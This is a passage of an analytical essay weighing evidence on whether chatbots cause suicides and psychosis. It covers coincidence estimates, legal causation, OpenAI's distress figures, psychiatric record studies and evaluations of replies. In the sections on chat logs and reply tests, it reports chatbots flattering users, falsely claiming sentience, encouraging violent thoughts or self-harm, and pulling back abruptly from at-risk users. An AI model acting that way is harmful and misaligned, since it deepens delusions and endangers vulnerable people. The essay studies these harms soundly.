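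Courts and regulators mostly use a safer version of the chatbot as the baseline. In a design-defect case, this is the "reasonable alternative design". ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") compares a product with the same product plus one more safeguard. A company can also test two versions of its chatbot side by side, but it can't run the same test against the friends a user might have talked to instead. Someone can nearly always imagine a safer version, so the law has to limit the comparison to designs that were practicable at the time.

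How much care a company owes is partly a moral question, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) explains why the facts alone cannot answer it. In one example, a man keeps golf clubs he would otherwise have given to Robin. A simple counterfactual test counts this as harming Robin, though most people would say Robin only missed a benefit. The paper solves this problem by comparing the outcome with a default that suits the situation. A waiter who gets no tip is not harmed in a European country where nobody expects one, but could be where tips are customary. The paper also leaves room for reasonable disagreement about the default, as there is over euthanasia.

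People have hardly begun to form shared expectations of chatbots. They expect little comfort from a search engine and a great deal from a therapist. A company that advertises its chatbot as a caring companion has given users reason to expect more than a search engine offers.

### How many users would die by coincidence

Suppose that chatbots had no effect on suicide whatever. Some users would still die by suicide, and the expected number is simple to calculate:

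expected deaths = number of users × general suicide rate.

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users when Insel wrote. At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The World Health Organization's latest global rate, for 2021, is 8.9 per 100,000, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). At that rate, about 107,000 of these users would die by suicide each year, or about 2,000 a week.

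| Assumption | Users | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT at its earlier size | 800 million | 9 | 72,000 |
| ChatGPT now, at the global rate | 1.2 billion | 8.9 | 107,000 |
| The same, if a quarter of users are duplicates | 900 million | 8.9 | 80,000 |
| Everyone at the Eastern Mediterranean rate | 1.2 billion | 4.0 | 48,000 |
| Everyone at the US rate | 1.2 billion | 13.7 | 164,000 |

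The result is only a rough guide. Radar Digital reported that OpenAI's figure may count some people twice. The product has also grown quickly. It had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, so the total for the whole of 2026 would be lower than 107,000. The mix of countries and ages also affects the result.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar calculation. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that 10% of those people had talked to ChatGPT, which gives 1,500 a week. Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?* quotes a psychologist who objects that the figure "conflates coincidence with causation". That is a fair criticism of anyone who presents the figure as a count of deaths that ChatGPT caused, but the calculation only estimates how many people who died by suicide had talked to ChatGPT.

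For the same reason, the calculation isn't evidence that ChatGPT causes no suicides. It assumes that the product has no effect, so it would also give about 107,000 suicides a year for a weather app with 1.2 billion similar users. To measure an effect, researchers would need to know how many users died by suicide and how many such deaths to expect among similar people who didn't use a chatbot. OpenAI has estimated how many users show possible signs of a mental health emergency, but that estimate is based on conversations and doesn't count deaths. If 120,000 ChatGPT users died by suicide in a year, the extra 13,000 might mean that the chatbot had caused deaths, or that unhappy people were more likely to use it.

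Counting lawsuits doesn't measure causation either. Some of the 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco concern psychosis and not a death. A death leads to a suit only if the family finds the conversations, suspects the chatbot and wants to go to court. If 17% of ChatGPT's users are American, the middle of a range that Insel suggests, and they die by suicide at the US rate, about 28,000 of them would die this way each year even if chatbots caused none of the deaths. 33 suits could still arise if about one in 850 of the bereaved families wrongly blamed a chatbot. The suits could also come from a much larger number of deaths that chatbots did cause, most of which nobody connected with a chatbot.

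A lawsuit can reveal what a chatbot wrote to a user before the user died, while the coincidence calculation predicts only how many users will die. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal user is good evidence of a hazard, but the family must still show that the hazard changed the outcome.

### What national statistics could hide

Suicides in the United States have fallen slightly since 2022, whereas we might expect national figures to rise if chatbots caused a great many suicides. The country had 49,476 suicides in 2022, the highest number on record, according to *Suicide Deaths* (KFF), and 49,316 in 2023, according to *US suicide rate declines 2%* (Becker's Behavioral Health). *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives 48,824 for 2024 and a provisional 48,789 for 2025.

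These totals could hide a substantial effect in either direction. Chance alone usually moves a count by up to about twice its square root, or about 440 for 48,800 deaths. The underlying rate also changes. It rose 37% between 2000 and 2018 and then fell 5% in two years, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Suicide rate falls slightly in 2024* (2025). A yearly change of about 2%, or nearly 1,000 deaths in the United States, is therefore ordinary.

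An extra 1,000 deaths a year among some 200 million American users would be an individual risk of about 5 in a million a year, five times the level below which HSE treats a risk as broadly acceptable. An increase of that size could still be indistinguishable from normal year-to-year variation in deaths.

A benefit of the same size would be just as hard to detect. There were 687 fewer suicides in 2025 than in 2022, but it would be rash to credit ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. KFF suggests other possible reasons, including the 988 crisis line, wider health benefits and the passing of the pandemic. Experts said it was hard to know exactly why the 2024 rate fell, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

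The data are worse worldwide. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, 73% of them in low- and middle-income countries. According to WHO, only 86 of the 183 countries covered have death records good enough to use directly. If chatbots raised every ChatGPT user's suicide risk by 5%, they would cause about 5,300 deaths a year, adding 0.7% to the world total. That increase is probably smaller than the error in the estimate.

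Looking at a narrower group helps only somewhat. In an age group with 6,000 suicides a year, chance moves the count by about 155, so an extra 300 deaths would stand out more than they would in the national total. But rates among the young have changed sharply for other reasons. In the United States, the rate for people aged 10 to 24 rose 62% between 2007 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and has since fallen (CDC, *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*).

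### The argument that most would have died anyway

A defender of chatbots could build an argument on these uncertainties:

1. With so many users, many would die by suicide whatever chatbots did.
2. Most of the people who died after confiding in a chatbot would therefore have died anyway.
3. Chatbots also keep some people alive, at least as many as die because of them.
4. The lives saved make up for the lives lost.
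5. The risk is therefore tolerable.

Insel accepts part of this. He writes that at this scale nobody should be surprised that some users die by suicide, as some people in therapy do, and that what matters is whether chatbots make things better or worse.

It is true that many users would die whatever chatbots did, but the general rate describes all users, most of whom are asking about recipes or homework. It reveals little about people who confide in a chatbot during a crisis. Suppose that a certain kind of use multiplies a person's risk by R. Among people who use the chatbot in that way, the share of deaths in excess of the expected number is

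(R − 1) ÷ R.

Let R be the death rate among users divided by the rate expected without the chatbot. If R is 1.05, about 5% of the deaths are excess deaths. If R is 3, two-thirds are. R might be close to 1 for the average user and much higher for someone who talks to a sycophantic chatbot all night. So even if most users who died would have died anyway, that might not be true of the people whose families are suing.

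A claim that a death would have happened anyway also needs a date, since everyone dies eventually. If a chatbot brings forward a suicide that would have happened five years later, a count over ten years shows no extra death, although the person has lost five years of life. In an extreme American case, *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's wire and died from the shock. The court held that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the company owed nothing for the loss of his life, though it might be liable for any conscious suffering from the shock.

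Most suicidal crises pass, so someone who dies because a chatbot made a crisis worse may have lost decades of life. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed 90 studies that followed people after self-harm. Between 0.5% and 2% of them died by suicide within a year, and somewhat more than 5% within nine years.

Another difficulty is that suicide has no single cause, as CDC also points out. Whether a chatbot made the difference depends on how the causes combine, although the lack of a single cause is sometimes taken to rule it out. If a man's illness, the loss of his job and a chatbot's replies were all necessary, he would have lived without the replies, so the chatbot harmed him even though it was one cause of several. If the replies and an online forum would each have been enough without the other, his death was overdetermined. Under a simple counterfactual test, neither then counts as having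 harmed him, because removing only one would not have saved him.

Lawyers know this problem from cases in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Courts have generally refused to let both fire-starters escape liability. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, a test under which each fire-starter can be liable.

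Under another old rule, a defendant is liable for the full injury even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. A careless cyclist who knocks over a man with brittle bones must pay for all his fractures, even though most people would only have been bruised. In the *Raine* case, OpenAI argues that the teenager's risk factors predated his use of ChatGPT, but under this rule that is not a complete defence. The rule applies only after the family has shown that the product made a difference, and a company is not liable under it for an illness that would have taken the same course without the product.

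The claim that chatbots save at least as many people as they kill is plausible but unproven. Insel calls the evidence on their effectiveness "thin". In a design-defect case, only lives saved by the disputed feature would count.

Even with perfect data, it isn't obvious that a life saved makes up for a life lost. A surgeon who has saved a hundred patients is still answerable for killing the next one through carelessness, because the dead patient gained nothing from the other operations. Two hypothetical chatbots with a million users each would have the same net benefit of 10 lives if one prevented 10 deaths and caused none, while the other prevented 30 and caused 20. Most people would surely prefer the first.

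This preference has limits. If the more dangerous chatbot prevented 60 deaths and still caused 20, its net benefit would be 40 lives, and insisting on the harmless one would cost 30. Suppose that a regulator gives each death caused w times the weight of a death prevented. It should choose the more dangerous product if

60 − 20w > 10,

that is, if w is less than 2.5. A regulator with a weight of 1 cares only about the net result, and one with an infinite weight would reject any product that ever killed anybody, including most medicines. A weight somewhat above 1 seems reasonable, but the choice is a moral one. It also matters who bears the danger. If all users had the same chance of being saved and the same smaller chance of being killed, each of them would have reason to accept the bargain. It is much less fair if adults get the benefit and teenagers bear most of the danger.

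### First-generation airbags

American regulators faced this problem in the 1990s, when airbags that saved adults were also killing children. Airbags then inflated with great force, partly to protect adults who weren't wearing seat belts. *Special Crash Investigations*, a history by the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, counts more than 290 deaths since 1990 from airbags that inflated in minor or moderate crashes. About 68% of the dead were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were children or infants. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 27,022 lives over roughly the same period, more than 90 for each life lost.

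The balance was less favourable for passengers. NHTSA estimated that by November 1996 airbags had saved 1,500 drivers but only 164 passengers, while passenger airbags had killed children in 31 crashes. An early airbag was probably more dangerous than none for a child in the front seat.

NHTSA could have argued that the overall benefit was large and that most victims had been misusing the product. More than 80% of those killed were unbelted or improperly restrained, and many of the infants were in rear-facing seats directly in front of an airbag, which the agency had warned against as early as 1991. The agency also campaigned to change people's behavior. The share of parents who thought it safe for children aged eight or under to ride in front of an airbag fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% in 2002.

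In 1997 NHTSA also changed a crash test so that manufacturers could fit less powerful airbags, and it let owners with good reason apply for an on-off switch. In 2000 it required airbags that posed less danger to children and small adults, and all new light vehicles had to have them by September 2007. Deaths from airbags peaked at 53 in 1997, including 31 children, according to Automotive Fleet. NHTSA confirmed one in 2008, in an older vehicle.

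The redesign was not the only reason child airbag deaths fell. Between 1995 and 2001, the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26% to 8%, and airbag deaths in that age group fell by about two-thirds, roughly as much as we would expect from the change in seating alone. But later comparisons of crashes found that children in the front seat were 45% less likely to die in a frontal crash with the redesigned airbags than with the first generation. Adults were about as safe as before, so on this evidence regulators' fear that weaker airbags would protect adults less well was largely unfounded.

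NHTSA could identify deaths caused by airbags much more easily than researchers can identify deaths caused by chatbots. People normally survive minor crashes, so if a child died in one and the injuries matched the airbag, investigators could be fairly sure that the child would otherwise have lived. They examined each case and confirmed or rejected it. Chatbot deaths have no clear equivalent of the minor crash. The closest may be a user with no history of mental illness who deteriorates over weeks of intense conversation, as some families allege. But a first episode of mental illness can also begin without a chatbot, so the inference is much weaker.

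### When net benefit settles the matter

NHTSA never proposed taking airbags out of cars, and their net benefit was a good reason to keep them. The agency now estimates that airbags saved more than 50,000 lives over 30 years. If the only options are to keep a product or remove it, and the people at risk are largely the people who benefit, a well-measured net benefit should usually be enough reason to keep it. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to ban chatbots because of some deaths if the ban would cause more.

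The decision is rarely that stark, because a company can usually change the design. It should then consider the net effect of the change. A chatbot that saved 90 people for every one it killed would be doing about as well as first-generation airbags, which regulators nevertheless made safer. By the same test, a company would be right to reject a safeguard that did more harm than good, as would be the case if refusing to talk to suicidal users caused more deaths than it prevented. This can be hard to establish, as the dispute over the antidepressant warning shows.

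A product's overall benefit also cannot justify exposing a group it harms if the company could protect that group without depriving everyone else. If a companion chatbot helped lonely adults but endangered 14-year-olds, the adults' gain would be a reason to offer it to adults, but it would not excuse failing to check users' ages. The case for offsetting harm with benefits to others is weaker still when the victim is a stranger whom a user attacks.

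A product's net benefit does not determine what the company owes to the people it has harmed. Since 1988, the United States has run a federal programme that compensates people injured by certain vaccines, even though these vaccines save far more people than they hurt and doctors still recommend them.

The net effect of chatbots is unknown, and much of the evidence that could show it is in the companies' own records. A company that defends its chatbot by saying it saves lives should therefore have to produce the evidence, much as manufacturers must in California design-defect cases.

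## What the comparative risk data show

OpenAI has published a few figures from its own records of ChatGPT use. Hospitals have searched patients' notes for mentions of chatbots, clinicians have graded chatbots' replies, and researchers have run surveys and some trials. Very little of this work counts how many users chatbots have harmed. Any comparison with cars or medicines therefore depends on what each figure measures and how many people or hours it covers.

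### OpenAI's counts of users in distress

The most familiar figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap. Based on the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, the newsletter Platformer converted these percentages into 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond.

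These figures count people who bring a serious problem to ChatGPT, not people it harms. They include people who were already suicidal and people whom the conversation helped. Platformer compared them with a survey finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT users are healthier than other people, because having such thoughts at some point in a year is far more common than revealing a plan to a chatbot in a particular week.

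The software that finds these conversations also makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide and the software detects 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 70 of the other 99,900, it flags 150 in total, or 0.15%. The published rate would then be 50% higher than the true rate, and nearly half of the flagged users would be false alarms, even though the software classified more than 99.9% of users correctly. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss more real cases.

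A weekly rate can't simply be turned into a yearly one either. The yearly figure would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but 52 times higher, or 7.8%, if different people did so each week.

OpenAI published these estimates along with test results for an update to GPT-5, the standard model in ChatGPT at the time.

| Topic | Weekly users showing signs | Desired replies in hard tests, earlier GPT-5 | Desired replies in hard tests, updated GPT-5 | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use |
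|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 80% |

The test scores come from more than 1,000 conversations on each topic. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw out bad replies and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless presented the 91% score as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. That failure rate could be much lower in ordinary use, and the score also covers other aspects of a good reply.

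The last column does describe real use, but only as a relative change. If 10% of replies fell short before the update, 3.5% would fall short after it. If 1% did, 0.35% would. If 1.2 million people each received one relevant reply a week, there would still be 42,000 bad replies a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second. A regulator would need to know which case is closer to the actual rate.

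Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. But they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore means the model closely followed OpenAI's own guidelines, but many clinicians might still have objected to some of the replies.

### Newer figures on teenagers

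More recently, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reported that nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. The same teenagers may also use it for company, so the figure is of little use for judging risk. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version with extra protections for users under 18 and new tests of how its models treat them. Those tests also use deliberately difficult cases.

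OpenAI's first report on teenage use followed on 7 October 2026. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is compatible with very heavy use by a few teenagers. If 98% used ChatGPT for 11 minutes a day and 2% used it for three hours, the average would be just over 14 minutes.

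OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. It presented this as evidence that its safeguards work. The figure means little without a comparison to how many chats end within five minutes when no reminder appears.

On the same day, the campaign group Common Sense Media published a much less favourable assessment. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, using the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the new version failed to refer users to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought it should. More than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent produced no alerts when testers explicitly discussed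 suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced alerts.

OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect its safeguards, because parental controls can take hours to activate and the testers may have finished too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI's explanation could account for some missing alerts, but hardly for the missed referrals, which do not depend on a parent's account. The Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, though it says it has full editorial independence. Its rate of one in four applies to its own prompts and cannot be used to estimate how many real teenagers went without help.

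### Psychiatric records in Tennessee and Denmark

Hospital records come closer to measuring harm because a clinician has examined the patient. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They kept patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and three raters then read the notes. Of the 73 patients who remained, 28 had psychosis that the raters linked to chatbot use and 17 had used a chatbot without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

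JAMA Psychiatry published the study in October 2026. The 28 cases came from 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). That is 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700 patients. The study covered a single medical centre, and nobody has clinically validated its rating system.

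The denominator is all mental health patients, including those who never used a chatbot and those whose clinicians never asked about it. Suppose half of the patients used chatbots and staff recorded only one case in five. The rate among users would then be 0.13%, ten times the published figure. The published figure could also overstate the risk, because some of the 28 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

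In 64% of the cases, the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms the patient already had. In another 21%, the chatbot was the subject of the delusion, such as when someone believes it is a god. The chatbot rarely set off new symptoms. If the raters were right, in most cases the chatbot made an episode worse than it would otherwise have been. That harm can still be large if it leads to months in hospital.

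About 61% of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggests that people in the early stages are eager for an explanation of what is happening to them. This is a problem for any safeguard that depends on a diagnosis, because most of these patients would not have had one when they began talking to the chatbot. With 28 people in each group, the percentages are imprecise.

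Of the study's 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers about 57% of the study's months, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and press reports had given clinicians a reason to ask about them. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4o's sycophancy was to blame.

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, reports a search of a Danish regional psychiatric service's notes for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The service had nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, and in 38 of them chatbot use seemed to have made an illness worse. That is 0.07%, about five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish team also counted suicidal thoughts, mania and eating disorders. PsyPost's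 *AI and mental health* puts the number with worse delusions at 11. Counting only those patients, the Danish rate is 0.02%, fairly close to Vanderbilt's.

Østergaard thinks the 38 cases are "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down. He attributes part of the increase in such notes to greater awareness among staff. The team does not claim to have shown cause and effect. Some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

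The low rates help explain why psychiatrists disagree about how common the problem is. The Vanderbilt team began its study after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of such patients but never saw one (*What to make of AI psychosis*, 2026). At Vanderbilt's rate, a clinician with 500 patients would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing a case in three years.

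The Vanderbilt rate does not give a sound estimate of cases among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Multiplying the two gives about 156,000 cases, but most users are not psychiatric patients, and most people who become psychotic are not treated at a hospital that searches its notes for mentions of chatbots. Case reports can't provide a rate. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, describes "AI-associated psychosis" as a label for symptoms that appear or worsen during chatbot use. It is not an established diagnosis, and the reports cannot show that the chatbot caused the symptoms.

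### What delusional users' chat logs contain

Records seldom include the conversations themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages in logs obtained from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, used a language model to label each message, and checked a sample of 560 by hand. Agreement between the model's labels and the researchers' was moderate, about the same as agreement among the researchers.

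More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm.

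These percentages do not describe ordinary users, because many participants came from a support group for people who believed that chatbots had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs that contained no delusions. Identifying which features are dangerous would also require similar logs from people who came to no harm, since flattery, for example, might be nearly as common in their conversations.

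The logs are better evidence of how a hazard may develop. Messages in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, though people who talk for longer may also be more likely to become attached. A company could test this with a version of its chatbot that declines romance.

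### Surveys and trials of benefit

Many people use chatbots for emotional support, but estimates of how many vary with the question asked. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of American teenagers said they had received emotional support from a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a nationwide survey of almost 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in which 25% had used one for mental health support. Moore and colleagues cite another survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI for companionship. These surveys could help establish how many people are exposed, but only if researchers agree on what counts as exposure.

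RAND, an American research organisation, asked 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 about using chatbots for mental health advice. According to Insel, 13.1% had sought such advice, rising to 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, and 92.7% of all users found it somewhat or very helpful. That satisfaction rate comes from roughly 140 people and doesn't measure whether their health improved. A sycophantic chatbot may seem especially helpful to someone whose beliefs it is making worse. Still, it would be wrong to dismiss what nearly all the users reported, particularly as some may have had nobody else to ask.

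Trials provide better evidence because they compare similar groups. Li and colleagues (2023), in npj Digital Medicine, pooled 15 randomised trials of conversational agents and found moderate reductions in symptoms of depression and distress. Most tested older programs that chose from prepared replies, which limits both how much they can help and how much harm they can do. The Therabot trial tested a generative chatbot, but compared it with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they aren't getting the treatment, which can make it look better than it would against a placebo or a human therapist. Østergaard was "not impressed" by the trials he had seen.

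In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues (2025), mostly from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using a chatbot.

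A chatbot designed for therapy can probably relieve some people's symptoms for a few weeks, but it is much less clear how long the benefit lasts.

### Tests of chatbot replies

Researchers who can't measure what happens to users often grade the chatbot's replies instead. This is faster and avoids experiments on suicidal people, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers define a good reply.

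In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues evaluated VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. One language model plays a user, and another grades the chatbot on whether it notices a risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of AI. Clinicians independently graded 90 simulated conversations. Their agreement with one another was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the automated grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The grader is therefore about as consistent as a clinician, so testing every new model is practical. But the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that employs most of the researchers, and gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were. The study shows that the grading is reliable,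 but not that chatbots with high scores prevent suicides.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 practising clinicians and trainees played fictional clients who revealed one risk factor after another, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. They wrote the clients' messages and graded 829 replies from the open model OLMo-2-32b. As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking.

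That contradicts clinical practice. Judd and colleagues cite research in which asking patients about suicide did not give them the idea and may have reduced suicidal thoughts. Their own finding gives some support to the worry that an abrupt refusal could leave a person feeling abandoned, but it concerns only one model from 2025 and no real users.

A warm and encouraging reply can be the wrong one for a psychotic user. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen and colleagues, JAMA Network) found that all three versions of ChatGPT it tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to prompts of the kind a psychotic person might write. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people used, so users who could not afford a subscription may have faced a greater hazard.

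*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, examined Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of its six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and has a commercial interest in it.

In the first comparison, Ash and three versions of GPT-5 were given 30 questions about suicide. GPT-5.2 answered directly 60% of the time and Ash 11%. The 60% figure makes GPT-5.2 look much less safe than it is, because the questions ranged from harmless to extremely dangerous. GPT-5.2 directly answered all of the least risky questions, as a student or worried parent would want, and almost none of the most dangerous. Its results on the second most dangerous group are more troubling. GPT-5 answered 34% of those questions directly and the later GPT-5.2 answered 56%, so a newer model is not necessarily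 more cautious.

The researchers then examined 20,000 conversations with Ash from users who had agreed to share them. A language model flagged about 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Insel reports that Ash's separate safety software had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash itself had given a suitable crisis response in 77 of those. The other three conversations mentioned self-harm but included no crisis information.

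Three misses can produce very different rates:

- Among all 20,000 conversations, the rate is 0.015%.
- Among the 800 flagged conversations, it is 0.38%, the figure that Stamatis and colleagues emphasise.
- Among the 80 risky conversations that the safety software had missed, it is 3.8%.

A regulator could use the first rate to estimate the total number of misses. A service with a million similar conversations a day would have about 150. The last rate shows how well the chatbot performs when the other safeguard has failed. All three rates are lower bounds because nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the first model did not select. They also measure only whether crisis information appeared, not whether anyone used it.

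Ash produced far more failures in the artificial tests than in real use. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that tests with fixed prompts can't replace continuous monitoring of real conversations. This seems right, even though the conclusion suits a company that does such monitoring. Fixed tests could also underestimate risk. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, while no single reply looks obviously unsafe, and a test of 20 exchanges would miss this drift.

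None of these clinical tests covers GPT-6 Astra, so they are already partly out of date. The Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment is more recent, but it is also based on conversations that testers made up.

### Chatbots beside cars, gas and medical treatment

According to the US vehicle safety regulator, about 40,900 people died on American roads in 2023, or 1.26 per 100 million vehicle miles. The table below compares this with HSE's figure for domestic gas.

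Psychotherapy is a closer comparison, and it also has risks. Crawford and colleagues (2016), in the British Journal of Psychiatry, surveyed 14,587 people who had received psychological treatment from the health service in England and Wales, and 5.2% reported lasting bad effects. But Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) pooled trials of psychotherapy for depression and found that 41% of psychotherapy patients responded to treatment within about two months, compared with 17% of those who received usual care.

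| Product or service | Unit of exposure | Rate of harm | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US, 2023 | 100 million vehicle miles | 1.26 deaths | Empty |
| Domestic gas, Britain, late 1990s | One person for a year | About 0.7 deaths per million | Empty |
| Antidepressants, children and adolescents | One patient in a short trial | About 2 more per 100 with suicidal thoughts or behaviour than on a placebo | About 11 more per 100 improved, in depression trials |
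| Psychotherapy | One patient treated | 5.2% reported lasting bad effects, with no comparison group | 41% responded, against 17% with usual care |
| Therabot | One participant for four weeks | Empty for rare harms, because the trial was too small | Depression symptoms fell by 51%, more than on a waiting list |
| Chatbots, psychiatric patients at Vanderbilt | One patient over about three and a half years | 13 recorded cases of linked psychosis per 100,000, cause unproven | Empty |
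| ChatGPT, all users | No agreed unit: a user, an hour or a conversation | Empty | Empty |

The benefit cells for cars and gas are empty because nobody needs a trial to show that a car gets people to work. The lack of a trial also hardly matters for everyday chatbot uses such as recipes or computer code, but it does matter when a company cites comfort to lonely or suicidal people as a reason to accept a risk to them.

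ChatGPT could look safe or dangerous depending on the unit used to measure risk. At an average of 30 miles an hour, American driving causes about 0.4 deaths per million hours. If 1.2 billion people each used ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day, they would spend about 110 billion hours on it in a year. It could then cause 41,000 deaths a year, and the company could still claim that it was no more dangerous per hour than driving. The same total would be 34 deaths per million users, about 50 times the rate for domestic gas.

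Comparing OpenAI's 0.15% with any harm rate in the table would be a worse mistake than choosing an unhelpful unit, because it would compare people in distress with people injured by a product. The psychotherapy equivalent of OpenAI's figure would be the share of patients who mention suicide to a therapist, which nobody treats as a measure of the harm therapists do.

Some narrower comparisons are sound. Running two models through the same test under the same conditions can show which gives better replies, as when OpenAI's clinicians compared GPT-4o and GPT-5. Therabot's result allows a fair comparison between using the chatbot and being on a waiting list over four weeks. The Vanderbilt and Danish figures for delusions are comparable as rough counts of what psychiatric staff record, but not as rates among chatbot users.

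A survey could cheaply compare chatbots with psychotherapy by using Crawford and colleagues' wording to ask people who use chatbots for emotional support whether they had experienced lasting bad effects. The answers would not prove that chatbots caused these effects, and people who had died or become very ill could not reply, but both surveys have those weaknesses.

### Filling the empty cells

In October 2025, two writers in Psychiatric Times said they knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. Existing incident trackers rely mainly on news reports and were not designed to produce rates of harm. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) logs the Danish study as one event, although it concerned 38 patients. A single lawsuit with heavy press coverage might appear just as prominently as the study.

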